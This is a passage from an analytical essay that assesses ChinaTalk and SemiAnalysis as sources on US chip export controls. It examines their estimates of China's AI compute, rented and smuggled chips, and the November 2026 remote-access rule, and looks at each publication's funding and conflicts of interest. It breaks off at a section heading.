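# ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis as reading for semiconductor and compute policy

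## The two publications and who recommends them

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers the semiconductor industry and publishes a newsletter. People often recommend both to those who want to work on semiconductor and compute policy.

Semiconductor and compute policy is about who may make, buy and use advanced chips. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The main US policy tool is export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations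 that exporters need a licence to supply.

### ChinaTalk

Jordan Schneider founded ChinaTalk and still hosts it. Apple's podcast listing shows 492 episodes and activity since 2017. At first, Schneider lived in Beijing and called the project ChinaEconTalk. According to an old biography at DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the newsletter then consisted of weekly translations of technology articles trending on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app.

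Schneider's training is in economics and history, not engineering. The profile page at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Schneider is an adjunct fellow, lists a master's in economics from Peking University's Yenching Academy, a history degree from Yale and proficiency in Chinese. It also lists earlier jobs at the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Lawfare, a national security law site, adds jobs at the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group and the Chinese short-video company Kwai.

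ChinaTalk was a side project for most of its life. ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, published at the end of 2025, calls that year its eighth, and only the third in which Schneider worked on it full time. ChinaTalk published over 150 newsletter editions and about a hundred podcast episodes that year. Ten were "emergency pods", episodes recorded quickly after news broke, and most of those dealt with export controls and tariffs. The rest of the programme went well beyond chips, covering Chinese elite politics, defence and a good deal of military history.

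The same review names four analysts who had joined Schneider: Lily Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Nick Corvino and Aqib Zakaria. Schneider describes ChinaTalk as a kind of think tank and says it takes only unrestricted funding and has too little of it to hire more people.

ChinaTalk put its newsletter audience at 65,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, up 60% in a year, and each show at 10,000 to 15,000 listens. Schneider's introductory page, *What is ChinaTalk?*, still gives an older figure of 35,000 free subscribers. Schneider compares ChinaTalk with other think tanks. The next-largest think-tank newsletter on Substack, which hosts ChinaTalk, had 35,000 subscribers, while Brookings, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations each had about 200,000 addresses on lists built over two decades.

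### SemiAnalysis

Dylan Patel's SemiAnalysis is larger than ChinaTalk and is a different sort of business. On its careers page, SemiAnalysis reports more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers and ranks itself first among technology publications on Substack, though some job advertisements on the same page still use an older figure of "more than 200,000". Both publications report their own numbers, and subscribers don't necessarily read the newsletter, so the figures are better for comparing scale than for measuring influence.

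SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter but earns money from institutional products, which are datasets and models that companies and investors buy separately from any newsletter subscription. Its industry models track data centres and chip factories, shipments of AI chips, networking equipment, memory and the total cost of owning a GPU. Another product, Core Research, turns the technical work into conclusions for investors in public stock markets. The company also has a consulting arm, a laboratory that takes chips apart, and ClusterMAX, a rating system for companies that rent out computing clusters. Its listed clients are large cloud companies, hedge funds, private equity and venture capital firms, AI companies and government agencies.

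The firm's hiring gives a fair idea of its purpose. Its jobs page listed 44 open roles, half of them in research. The firm wants a networking hardware analyst with two or three years in equity research, investment banking or similar work, and considers a technical background optional. It is also hiring for a new capital markets team to work out how the industry will finance an estimated $11 trillion of AI investment through 2029. Policy is a small part of this, though export controls concern the same subjects the firm studies (how many chips exist, where they are and who can make more).

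### Why newcomers need a guide to the news

Few people were available to teach this subject when the reading advice took shape. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends the field to people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Its career review *Expert in AI hardware* estimated that as of mid-2023 only 10 to 20 full-time equivalents motivated by that worry were working on compute governance, which means using control over chips to govern AI. It estimated that another 3 to 12 were using hardware trends to forecast AI progress. These estimates leave out trade lawyers, industry analysts and officials with other motives, but they give a sense of how few courses or textbooks there were.

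The rules have also changed almost every year. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking for China, and a year later it revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The AI Diffusion rule followed in January 2025. As the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) summarised it, the rule set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and controlled the weights of closed AI models, with compliance due from 15 May. Before that date, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under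 conditions. One condition, in the text filed with the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. A rule on remote access followed in November 2026.

Remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider, had been a large gap in the export controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in a third country. Chip smuggling, by contrast, moves the controlled chips themselves to a barred buyer, often through a third country. ChinaTalk estimated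 that the cloud route supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute.

Accounts of the new rule give different dates because it appeared in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection on Monday 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, it is in force while BIS takes comments, until 19 January 2027. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

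The main provision regulates cloud computing through chip licences. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Data centres already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

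Morrison Foerster lists several other changes. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, now requires a licence, but qualifying buyers headquartered in the US are exempt. Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the strictest category. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion rule, about eighteen months after BIS stopped defending it.

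A newcomer needs three kinds of knowledge to understand what the 12-million threshold means in practice, and one of them is engineering. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of AI training.

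Trade law determines what counts toward the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres that share workloads, and liability depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction or when the use of the chips later changed. Someone also has to establish whether a customer in Singapore has a parent company in Shenzhen, and whether the Chinese government would prefer its companies to rent American chips or buy domestic ones. Hardly anyone comes to the subject with all of this knowledge.

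Books and journals cannot publish this quickly. Schneider's *ChinaTalk* podcast carried an emergency episode on the 132-page remote-access rule on 16 November, the day BIS filed it. The two law firms' alerts are dated 19 November.

### The reading lists

Published reading lists support only a weaker version of the advice. Four lists related to chips, China or AI security mention one or both publications, mostly as entries among many others, and none describes the pair as the main sources for chip policy.

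80,000 Hours recommends SemiAnalysis in one line: "Follow the SemiAnalysis newsletter for updates in the semiconductor industry". The line is fourth of six general items under "Further recommendations", below four "Top recommendations" that include a CNAS report on building controls into chips and a research paper on computing power and AI governance. The list does not include ChinaTalk. The page has no clear date. Its staffing estimates are from mid-2023, but the CNAS report came out in 2024, so someone has revised the list since then.

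Another of those top recommendations is *Transformative AI and Compute*, a reading list by Lennart Heim, a leading researcher on compute governance. It includes well over a hundred papers, articles and talks, which Heim introduces as a selection rather than a course to read in order. Both publications appear near the end, under "Others". SemiAnalysis is the first of four semiconductor newsletters, followed by Asianometry, Fabricated Knowledge and Semi-Literate, though nothing indicates that the order is a ranking. ChinaTalk is the last entry under podcasts, where Heim picks out a 2023 episode on Huawei and "many interesting episodes" on the export controls of autumn 2022.

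Heim also lists both publications as sources on the October 2022 controls. That section includes a SemiAnalysis overview, filed under "media summaries" next to one from the New York Times, and a ChinaTalk interview with Kevin Wolf about the new rules. This is a stronger endorsement than a place in a list of newsletters, since Heim chose those pieces over others for a reader who wants to understand a particular rule. But Heim last updated the list in November 2023, with minor changes in 2024, and it covers only the first two rounds of controls.

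The 80,000 Hours and Heim lists both name SemiAnalysis, but their recommendations are not entirely independent. 80,000 Hours refers its readers to Heim's list, which refers them back to the 80,000 Hours review. Heim has also been a guest on ChinaTalk and wrote an article with Schneider and Tim Fist in 2023 about Chinese firms evading chip controls. These ties don't make the recommendations wrong. In a field this small, people who know a publication well enough to recommend it have often worked with its author.

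The most recent list, *China x AI Reference list*, focuses on China. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) first published it in February 2024 and updated it in June 2025. They call it a longlist and warn that it is "not a snapshot of the 3 most important readings per topic area". They cite about eight ChinaTalk items, on subjects from China's algorithm registry to the 2023 export controls. They also name ChinaTalk among their "Key resources", alongside Concordia AI's newsletter on AI safety in China, the German think tank MERICS, Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism, Chip Capitols (a newsletter written by someone with semiconductor industry experience) and many Chinese-language accounts, three of them devoted to semiconductors. They describe ChinaTalk's debate on whether China is racing towards artificial general intelligence as "more of a poppy analysis", though one with many useful sources.

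SemiAnalysis appears only once in the list, in an appendix on export controls. The entry is a 2023 article about a Huawei phone chip, which argues that US sanctions had failed, and the compilers follow it with an article that takes a different view of the chip. The section on semiconductors leaves SemiAnalysis out and starts with overviews from the Alan Turing Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. This is probably partly due to scope, since a list about China and AI has less reason to include a newsletter about the chip industry in general.

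Only one of the four lists puts the two publications close together and near the top. The recommendations page of the AI Security Forum newsletter on Substack shows three choices by Caleb Parikh: SemiAnalysis, Asianometry and ChinaTalk. This list is the closest of the four to the advice newcomers hear, but it also gives the least detail. The page is undated and has a short blurb for each newsletter, without explaining why Parikh chose them or what a reader should use them for.

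ChinaTalk also publishes career advice, so some newcomers will get their guidance on entering the field from one of the two publications. Its *Best Of* collection includes Schneider's early-career guide to policy work, revised in July 2025, which covers how to read, why to write, advanced degrees and learning Chinese.

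## The case for reading both

The argument for reading both is that each covers half of the subject. ChinaTalk explains what a chip rule forbids and how Chinese officials and companies will probably respond. Whether the rule works depends on how many chips there are, who builds them into servers and where the servers go, which SemiAnalysis tracks. The reading lists don't spell this argument out, but Schneider seems to accept it. SemiAnalysis analysts appeared on ChinaTalk after the rules of October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, and when Dylan Patel returned in April 2025 to discuss Huawei and tariffs, ChinaTalk subtitled the episode "SemiAnalysis saves the day".

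### How ChinaTalk covers a new rule

ChinaTalk's usual method is to find people who have written export controls and question them at length while others are still reading the new rule. After BIS released the first chip controls on a Friday in October 2022, Schneider interviewed Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former BIS official with thirty years' experience, that weekend. *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) came out the following Tuesday. For the AI Diffusion rule, Schneider's *EMERGENCY POD* brought together Patel, Lennart Heim, the chip-policy specialist Jimmy Goodrich and Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*. Schneider and Ottinger's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025) did the same for a Chinese rule on rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, in which Beijing claimed jurisdiction over the whole AI chip supply chain.

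A quick first reading may be wrong, and Schneider admits this. *New Export Controls!* (2023), bylined Pagoda Capital News, opens with Schneider telling listeners that "recording this soon is irresponsible!" and that the panel's views are half-baked.

The 16 November 2026 episode on the remote-access rule is a good example of what the format adds. Schneider's guests were Chris McGuire and Julian Gewirtz. Both served on the National Security Council (NSC) under President Biden, where McGuire worked on technology and Gewirtz on China and Taiwan. They saw the rule as an attempt to close three loopholes: diversion through third countries, cloud rental, and Chinese designers' access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

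Much of the remaining discussion was about things a law firm's alert would leave out. In its own press release, the Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the NSC with writing the rule, and the guests discussed what that meant for Commerce's credibility. They asked whether Xi Jinping would retaliate or wait and try to talk President Trump into loosening the controls. They also discussed what Schneider calls the Northern Virginia problem. If the rule doesn't apply inside the US, Chinese firms that rent chips in Johor, Malaysia, could rent them near Washington instead. Finally, they discussed whether export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", a reference to the French bank that paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions.

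Both guests had worked for the administration that wrote most of the earlier controls, so a listener gets an insider's account rather than a neutral one, but it was available very early. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) gave the view from CSIS, another Washington think tank, two days later.

### Where "two-fifths" comes from

Schneider introduced the episode with an estimate that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The estimate probably comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote in spring 2026. Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can use, and converted them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100.

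| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The rows add up to about 2.8 million, and rented chips make up 36% of that, or about two-fifths. If the other rows stay at their central values, the range for rented chips puts their share between a quarter and a half.

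For the rented chips, Zakaria listed known clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes. The largest is a cluster in Johor that the US cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent. Others include Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and American, European and other Asian data centres found in tender documents and press reports. Zakaria then added a multiplier for clusters that nobody has found and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from each range many thousands of times and records the totals. The multiplier is guesswork, and Zakaria calls the whole estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". All four big American cloud providers declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. But Zakaria published the code and assumptions, so readers can rerun the estimate with different numbers.

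In the article, Zakaria doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, citing latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. That claim looks wrong, because during training most data moves between chips in the same building, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. A reader made a similar objection in the comments and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

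ChinaTalk also published a cross-check, but it is weaker than it looks. In a companion piece, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino started from demand and, without having seen Zakaria's result, also reached 2.8 million H100e. Corvino estimated that serving Chinese AI users keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If each chip is busy 55% of the time, as Corvino assumes, that requires about 431,000 H100e, and training adds another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino reached 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of China's whole fleet is working at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino also describes the result as China's stock of chips, including every chip it has bought, whereas over a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese firms only rent.

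Outside estimates are better support. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, added up reported deals and got about 670,000 H100e, which would cut the rented share to 27%. King's upper limit of 9 million is just all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts smuggled and rented chips together at almost half of China's AI compute, compared with 52% for the same two rows in Zakaria's table.

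Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that ending remote access, smuggling and licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would widen the US lead in compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. This implies the three channels would otherwise supply about half of Chinese firms' compute. "Two-fifths" is therefore a reasonable central guess for rented chips, though "between a quarter and a half" would better reflect the uncertainty.

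### China's own chips

ChinaTalk's work on Chinese industry is less hurried. Zakaria's count includes nine Chinese chip designers besides Huawei. Their shipments can be worked out mostly from company reports, but few American readers would know where to start with those reports. In *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, published on ChinaTalk in April 2025, Ray Wang and Lily Ottinger concluded that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, was only three to four years behind in high-bandwidth memory. The US had restricted sales of that memory to China four months earlier, so CXMT's progress helps determine how long the restriction will matter.

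Memory is only one limit on Chinese production. A chip also needs processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and SemiAnalysis is the better source on these. It estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The total of 1.31 million is close to Zakaria's count of 1.25 million. SemiAnalysis also found that Huawei could not have reached these numbers with Chinese factories alone. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls, and was drawing down the stockpile. A reader who saw only the shipment figures would overestimate how much Chinese factories were producing.

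Newcomers also seem to value Schneider's early-career policy guide, which has more than twice as many likes as anything else on the first page of ChinaTalk's *Best Of* collection.

### How SemiAnalysis follows the chips

The Huawei numbers come from the kind of work SemiAnalysis sells. Its main product on this subject is the Accelerator Model, a dataset for institutional clients. According to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), the model tracks the production and destination of every AI chip. Another product, ChipBook, supplied the charts of server trade and average prices by country that SemiAnalysis used in its public argument about smuggling.

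SemiAnalysis estimates smuggling by comparing the number of GPUs leaving the countries that make and assemble them with the data centres and installed GPUs that it can find outside China. For as long as the firm has kept track, exports have been well above what it can find. Its analysts call the missing chips "GPUs Without Borders" and conclude that many went to China.

This is a sensible way to look for something that people are hiding, and few others have enough data to try it. Its weakness is that any error in either count carries over into the difference. King puts worldwide sales of AI chips from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If an analyst overlooked 5% of those in warehouses or unreported data centres, a million H100e would appear to be missing, more than twice Zakaria's estimate for all smuggling.

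### The argument from trade statistics

SemiAnalysis based part of its case on public data in December 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) start *No Red Flags* with a mismatch in customs records: China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China. They call their public sources "infallible".

They also explain most of the mismatch themselves. China records the country that made the goods, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and someone there sends it on to China, China counts an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia. So the ratio shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. It does not show that anyone broke the law, because ordinary servers travel the same way and need no licence. The ratio is as high as 75 partly because its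 denominator, Taiwan's direct shipments to China, is so small.

The price evidence is much better. Customs agencies record servers of every kind under one code, so Nanos and colleagues divided value by units for the trade involving Indonesia and Malaysia and got $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. The units must be whole servers, because no single chip costs that much, although they write that only one type of chip does. A seizure in Malaysia in October 2026 supports the estimate. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) gives the value, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports 30 servers, or about $400,000 each. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that, so most of the money in this trade must be for AI hardware.

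An average price can't show which AI hardware was shipped, though. Washington had allowed some sales of the H200 by then, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those chips had entered mainland China. At eight chips per server and $400,000 per server, these legal imports would be worth $2 billion. Nanos and colleagues also note that the average price on the Malaysian route is higher than for servers going to the United States, and infer that more AI chips travel by that route. The higher price suggests a larger proportion of AI servers, or more expensive ones, but it doesn't show which route carries more AI chips.

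They put the value visible in public statistics at at least about $11 billion for 2026. They also cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and take this as a sign that Nvidia knows how risky the shipments are. The order is weak evidence of past smuggling, since the November rule requires a licence for those shipments and any careful company would have stopped them.

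Trade data also miss some smuggling. The smugglers in the Malaysian case had declared the servers as electric components, so searching under the customs code for servers would not have found them. The data don't include the final user either.

Two other studies used trade records differently. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion going to China. Chinese customs has less reason to hide this trade because selling these chips is legal in China, so goods that appear only in its records are suspicious. Part of the gap could still come from servers assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore or Hong Kong, if China recorded their origin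 as Malaysia but Malaysia didn't record their destination as China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments whose paperwork named a restricted Nvidia chip. It found 50, worth $13.4 million in all, that had gone to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says the true volume is almost certainly higher. The customs totals are in the billions, but they don't show which chips the servers contained.

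### How much of the 1.5 gigawatts can outsiders confirm?

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a separate, larger claim on 12 November 2026, within about a day of Huang's resignation. They wrote that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the Accelerator Model, not the trade statistics. They did not say whether it measures the power of the chips alone or of the whole data centres around them, and the difference is large. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the figure into as many as 1.5 million GPUs.

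A smuggling case gives a rough conversion from power to chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of chips in them at about 80,000, and Grunewald estimates the servers would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. That is about 1.25 kilowatts a chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1.2 million chips.

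| Estimate | Period | Smuggled chips | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | to November 2026 | about 1.2 million (converted) | none given |

The three estimates with ranges are less independent than they look. CNAS (2025) used a model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist to extrapolate from known cases. Zakaria used the CNAS result for 2024 and added a new estimate for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for half of its work, multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. For the new half, it listed every public allegation of diverted chips, totaling nearly 300,000 H100e, and scaled that up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light.

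More than a third of that list is one disputed case, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and others. Megaspeed had bought about 136,000 chips, and Nvidia's auditors at first could not find 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

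These estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they don't contradict a higher figure for late 2026. Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would draw about 0.6 gigawatts. The $11 billion of 2026 trade that SemiAnalysis found would add a little over 0.4 gigawatts if all of it was smuggled AI servers, which is a generous assumption. Public evidence therefore supports about one gigawatt at most. SemiAnalysis believes that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-exports from the United States, which might account for the rest, but the details are in data that it sells. The claim of large-scale smuggling is well supported without SemiAnalysis. The figure of 1.5 gigawatts is plausible, but a reader who cites it is relying on the firm's private data.

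### Where the two disagree

Reading both also helps because they draw different conclusions about Chinese firms renting American chips. Zakaria argues that renting leaves the export controls on those chips "impotent". Patel and colleagues see advantages in having Chinese labs use American chips outside China, because the profits go to American companies and Washington can watch what the labs do and cut them off almost instantly. Someone who read only SemiAnalysis might miss a reason to doubt that Washington can watch them. Zakaria could not get any large American cloud provider to say how much compute it rents to Chinese firms, and King knew of no provider that reports the figure to the US government.

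## The case against relying on them

ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis disagree about whether Chinese firms should be able to rent American chips, but both argue in terms of American interests, so someone who reads only these two will see a fairly narrow range of views. SemiAnalysis has financial interests in the industry it covers, and outsiders can't check much of its evidence. The two publications also often draw on the same people.

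### The view from Washington

When a new rule comes out, ChinaTalk's guests are mostly American policy specialists, several of them former officials. Kevin Wolf worked at BIS, and Chris McGuire and Julian Gewirtz worked at the National Security Council. ChinaTalk also promotes its readership among officials to advertisers. On the introductory page, Schneider writes that ChinaTalk readers "quite literally write the policies" on China. The page carries praise from two national security advisers, H.R. McMaster and Jake Sullivan, who held the job when the Biden administration wrote the first chip controls.

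The choice of guests probably affects which questions come up. In the episode on the remote-access rule, the guests concentrated on loopholes and enforcement, which would interest someone drafting the next rule. People who served in the administration that wrote the earlier controls are less likely to ask whether the US should limit China's computing power at all. A newcomer could come away assuming that tighter controls are better without having heard anyone defend the idea. This is an inference from the guests and topics, and other episodes may balance it.

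ChinaTalk does publish disagreement. "Is China Racing to AGI?" (April 2025) was a debate about whether China is trying to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Much of the urgency behind chip controls depends on the answer. ChinaTalk's article on CXMT's progress also gives reason to doubt that the memory controls will hold China back for long. Patel, a regular guest, thinks badly designed controls hurt the United States.

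"Competitive" describes ChinaTalk's outlook more fairly than "hawkish". In an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Schneider argued for more investment in China studies as a way to reduce catastrophic risk "or, for that matter, increase US competitiveness".

SemiAnalysis won't correct for this outlook, because it mostly shares it. In November 2026 Patel and colleagues complained about "the China hawks winning", but on the grounds that poorly designed restrictions damage US interests. Three weeks later Nanos and colleagues announced that "The Intelligence War has begun". Reading both publications gives a good range of opinion on tactics, but much less sense of how the controls look to a Malaysian official or a Chinese researcher.

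### Who pays SemiAnalysis

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that SemiAnalysis projected revenue of over $100 million for the year. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which draws on The Information's reporting, puts the previous year's figure at $20 million and a full newsletter subscription at $500 a year. Only a minority of the 250,000 or so subscribers paid. If one in twenty did, the newsletter would bring in about $6 million. Nearly all the rest must come from companies and investors, and Wallstreetcn reports that the companies SemiAnalysis writes about are often its clients. The buyers include Nvidia's internal teams and, according to SemiAnalysis, "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs.

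Patel also invests in startups. Wallstreetcn reports that he has stakes in about 20, including Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab and the chip startup Enfabrica, which made a licensing and hiring deal with Nvidia worth over $900 million. The Information reported that Patel hoped to move into venture capital next. According to *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, a profile on the website of the conference organiser AI Engineer, SemiAnalysis also entered a research partnership with the fund manager Tema ETFs in 2026, and a set of funds is planned.

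Patel fired an employee, Wei Zhou, in early 2026, and they then sued each other. Wallstreetcn reports that Zhou accuses Patel of asking for inside information about Fluidstack, a GPU cloud company, to use in SemiAnalysis research, and of firing Zhou for refusing. Patel had earlier set up an investment vehicle to raise money for Fluidstack. Patel's suit gives other reasons for the dismissal, and neither side would comment on the litigation. These claims are unproven, but they worried several clients enough to call and ask how SemiAnalysis handled their information. The firm planned to commission an outside report to reassure them.

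SemiAnalysis also rates Fluidstack, which announced in November 2025 that it had received a Gold award in the firm's ClusterMAX ratings and placed among the top six companies (Fluidstack, 2025). When SemiAnalysis launched the system, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that none of the firm's pay from clients was related to the ratings. That disclosure doesn't cover a founder who has raised money for a company on the list.

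The firm's conflict rules have a similar gap. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* describes annual training, monitoring of personal accounts, and limits on trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities and any others that feature prominently in recent or planned articles. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices*, a second version on the company's main website, adds that staff need approval before every trade. These are serious rules for a newsletter publisher, but they focus on traded securities. Neither summary mentions stakes in private startups, the kind of holding at issue with Fluidstack, though the full handbook may cover them.

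Patel responds by pointing to the results. Prime Intellect, another company he invested in, got only a Bronze rating, and its co-founder Vincent Weisser told reporters that Patel can act "independently of his financial interests". One low rating is weak evidence, though an investor who wanted to profit from the ratings would probably have started by inflating that one.

Patel's treatment of Nvidia is better evidence. In The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), Patel recalls that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published details of an upcoming conference. In March 2026 Huang praised SemiAnalysis on stage, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips. The claim that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China was also unfavourable to Nvidia, which is a customer.

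SemiAnalysis's conflicts of interest matter most for its judgements of individual companies. They matter less for its chip counts, because it sells the same numbers to chipmakers, cloud companies and hedge funds, which want different things to be true and would all lose money on bad data. Its policy opinions fall somewhere in between. For example, its argument that Washington benefits when Chinese labs rent American chips may well be right, but it also suits the cloud companies that buy the firm's research.

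### ChinaTalk's sponsors

ChinaTalk has less money at stake, and its ties are different. Schneider has a fellowship at CNAS and sells access to an audience of officials. The introductory page offers "native advertising" (advertisements made to look like ordinary articles), sponsored content, and paid interviews "where the fit is right". Paid interviews are a particular problem for a publication that relies mainly on interviews, unless they are obviously labelled.

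The page is out of date, though, and by the end of 2025 Schneider was saying that ChinaTalk took only unrestricted funding. Unrestricted funding is better than project funding because the donor can't choose the topic, but the publisher still has an interest in keeping the donor. A programme that depends on getting former officials on air within hours of a new rule also has some reason not to antagonise them.

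### What a reader can check

The paywall is a smaller problem for policy readers than it first appears. SemiAnalysis marks both of its recent articles on Huang and China as paid, but much of each is free to read. In the December article, Nanos and colleagues put the trade statistics in the free part and their predictions behind the paywall. A student who can't spend $500 a year misses the forecasts but can still examine the public evidence. The charts name two products that SemiAnalysis sells, the Accelerator Model and ChipBook, but a patient reader could look up the customs figures behind them.

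Private data is a bigger problem, and paying for the newsletter doesn't solve it. Nanos and colleagues write that they have "many private sources" for smuggling and will show only the public ones. For details of re-exports from the United States, they refer readers to the Accelerator Model, which is sold separately.

Even a client who buys the model gets estimates, some of which presumably rest on what people in the supply chain told an analyst in confidence. A cloud company can check the model against its own purchases, and Nvidia can check it against its own shipments. A congressional aide has no such records and can't repeat the work, but can ask whether a number is plausible and whether anyone else has reached it independently.

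SemiAnalysis's newsletter, which policy people read and quote, also gets less formal review than the firm's research for institutional investors. A supervisory analyst with a Series 16 qualification, the US licence for approving research reports at brokerages, reads the institutional research before it goes out but does not review the newsletter, according to the firm's compliance pages. Such a review mainly checks compliance with research standards and wouldn't catch every factual mistake.

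The use of unnamed sources can be defended on the grounds that people who know much about smuggling are rarely willing to give their names. Newspapers rely on such sources too, and SemiAnalysis has used them successfully. In 2023 Patel published an internal Google memo about the threat from open-source AI after confirming with insiders that it was genuine. That is a good reason to take the firm's reporting seriously, but it helps less with a number like 1.5 gigawatts, where a reader needs to know the method and the margin of error.

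### The article on Huang's resignation

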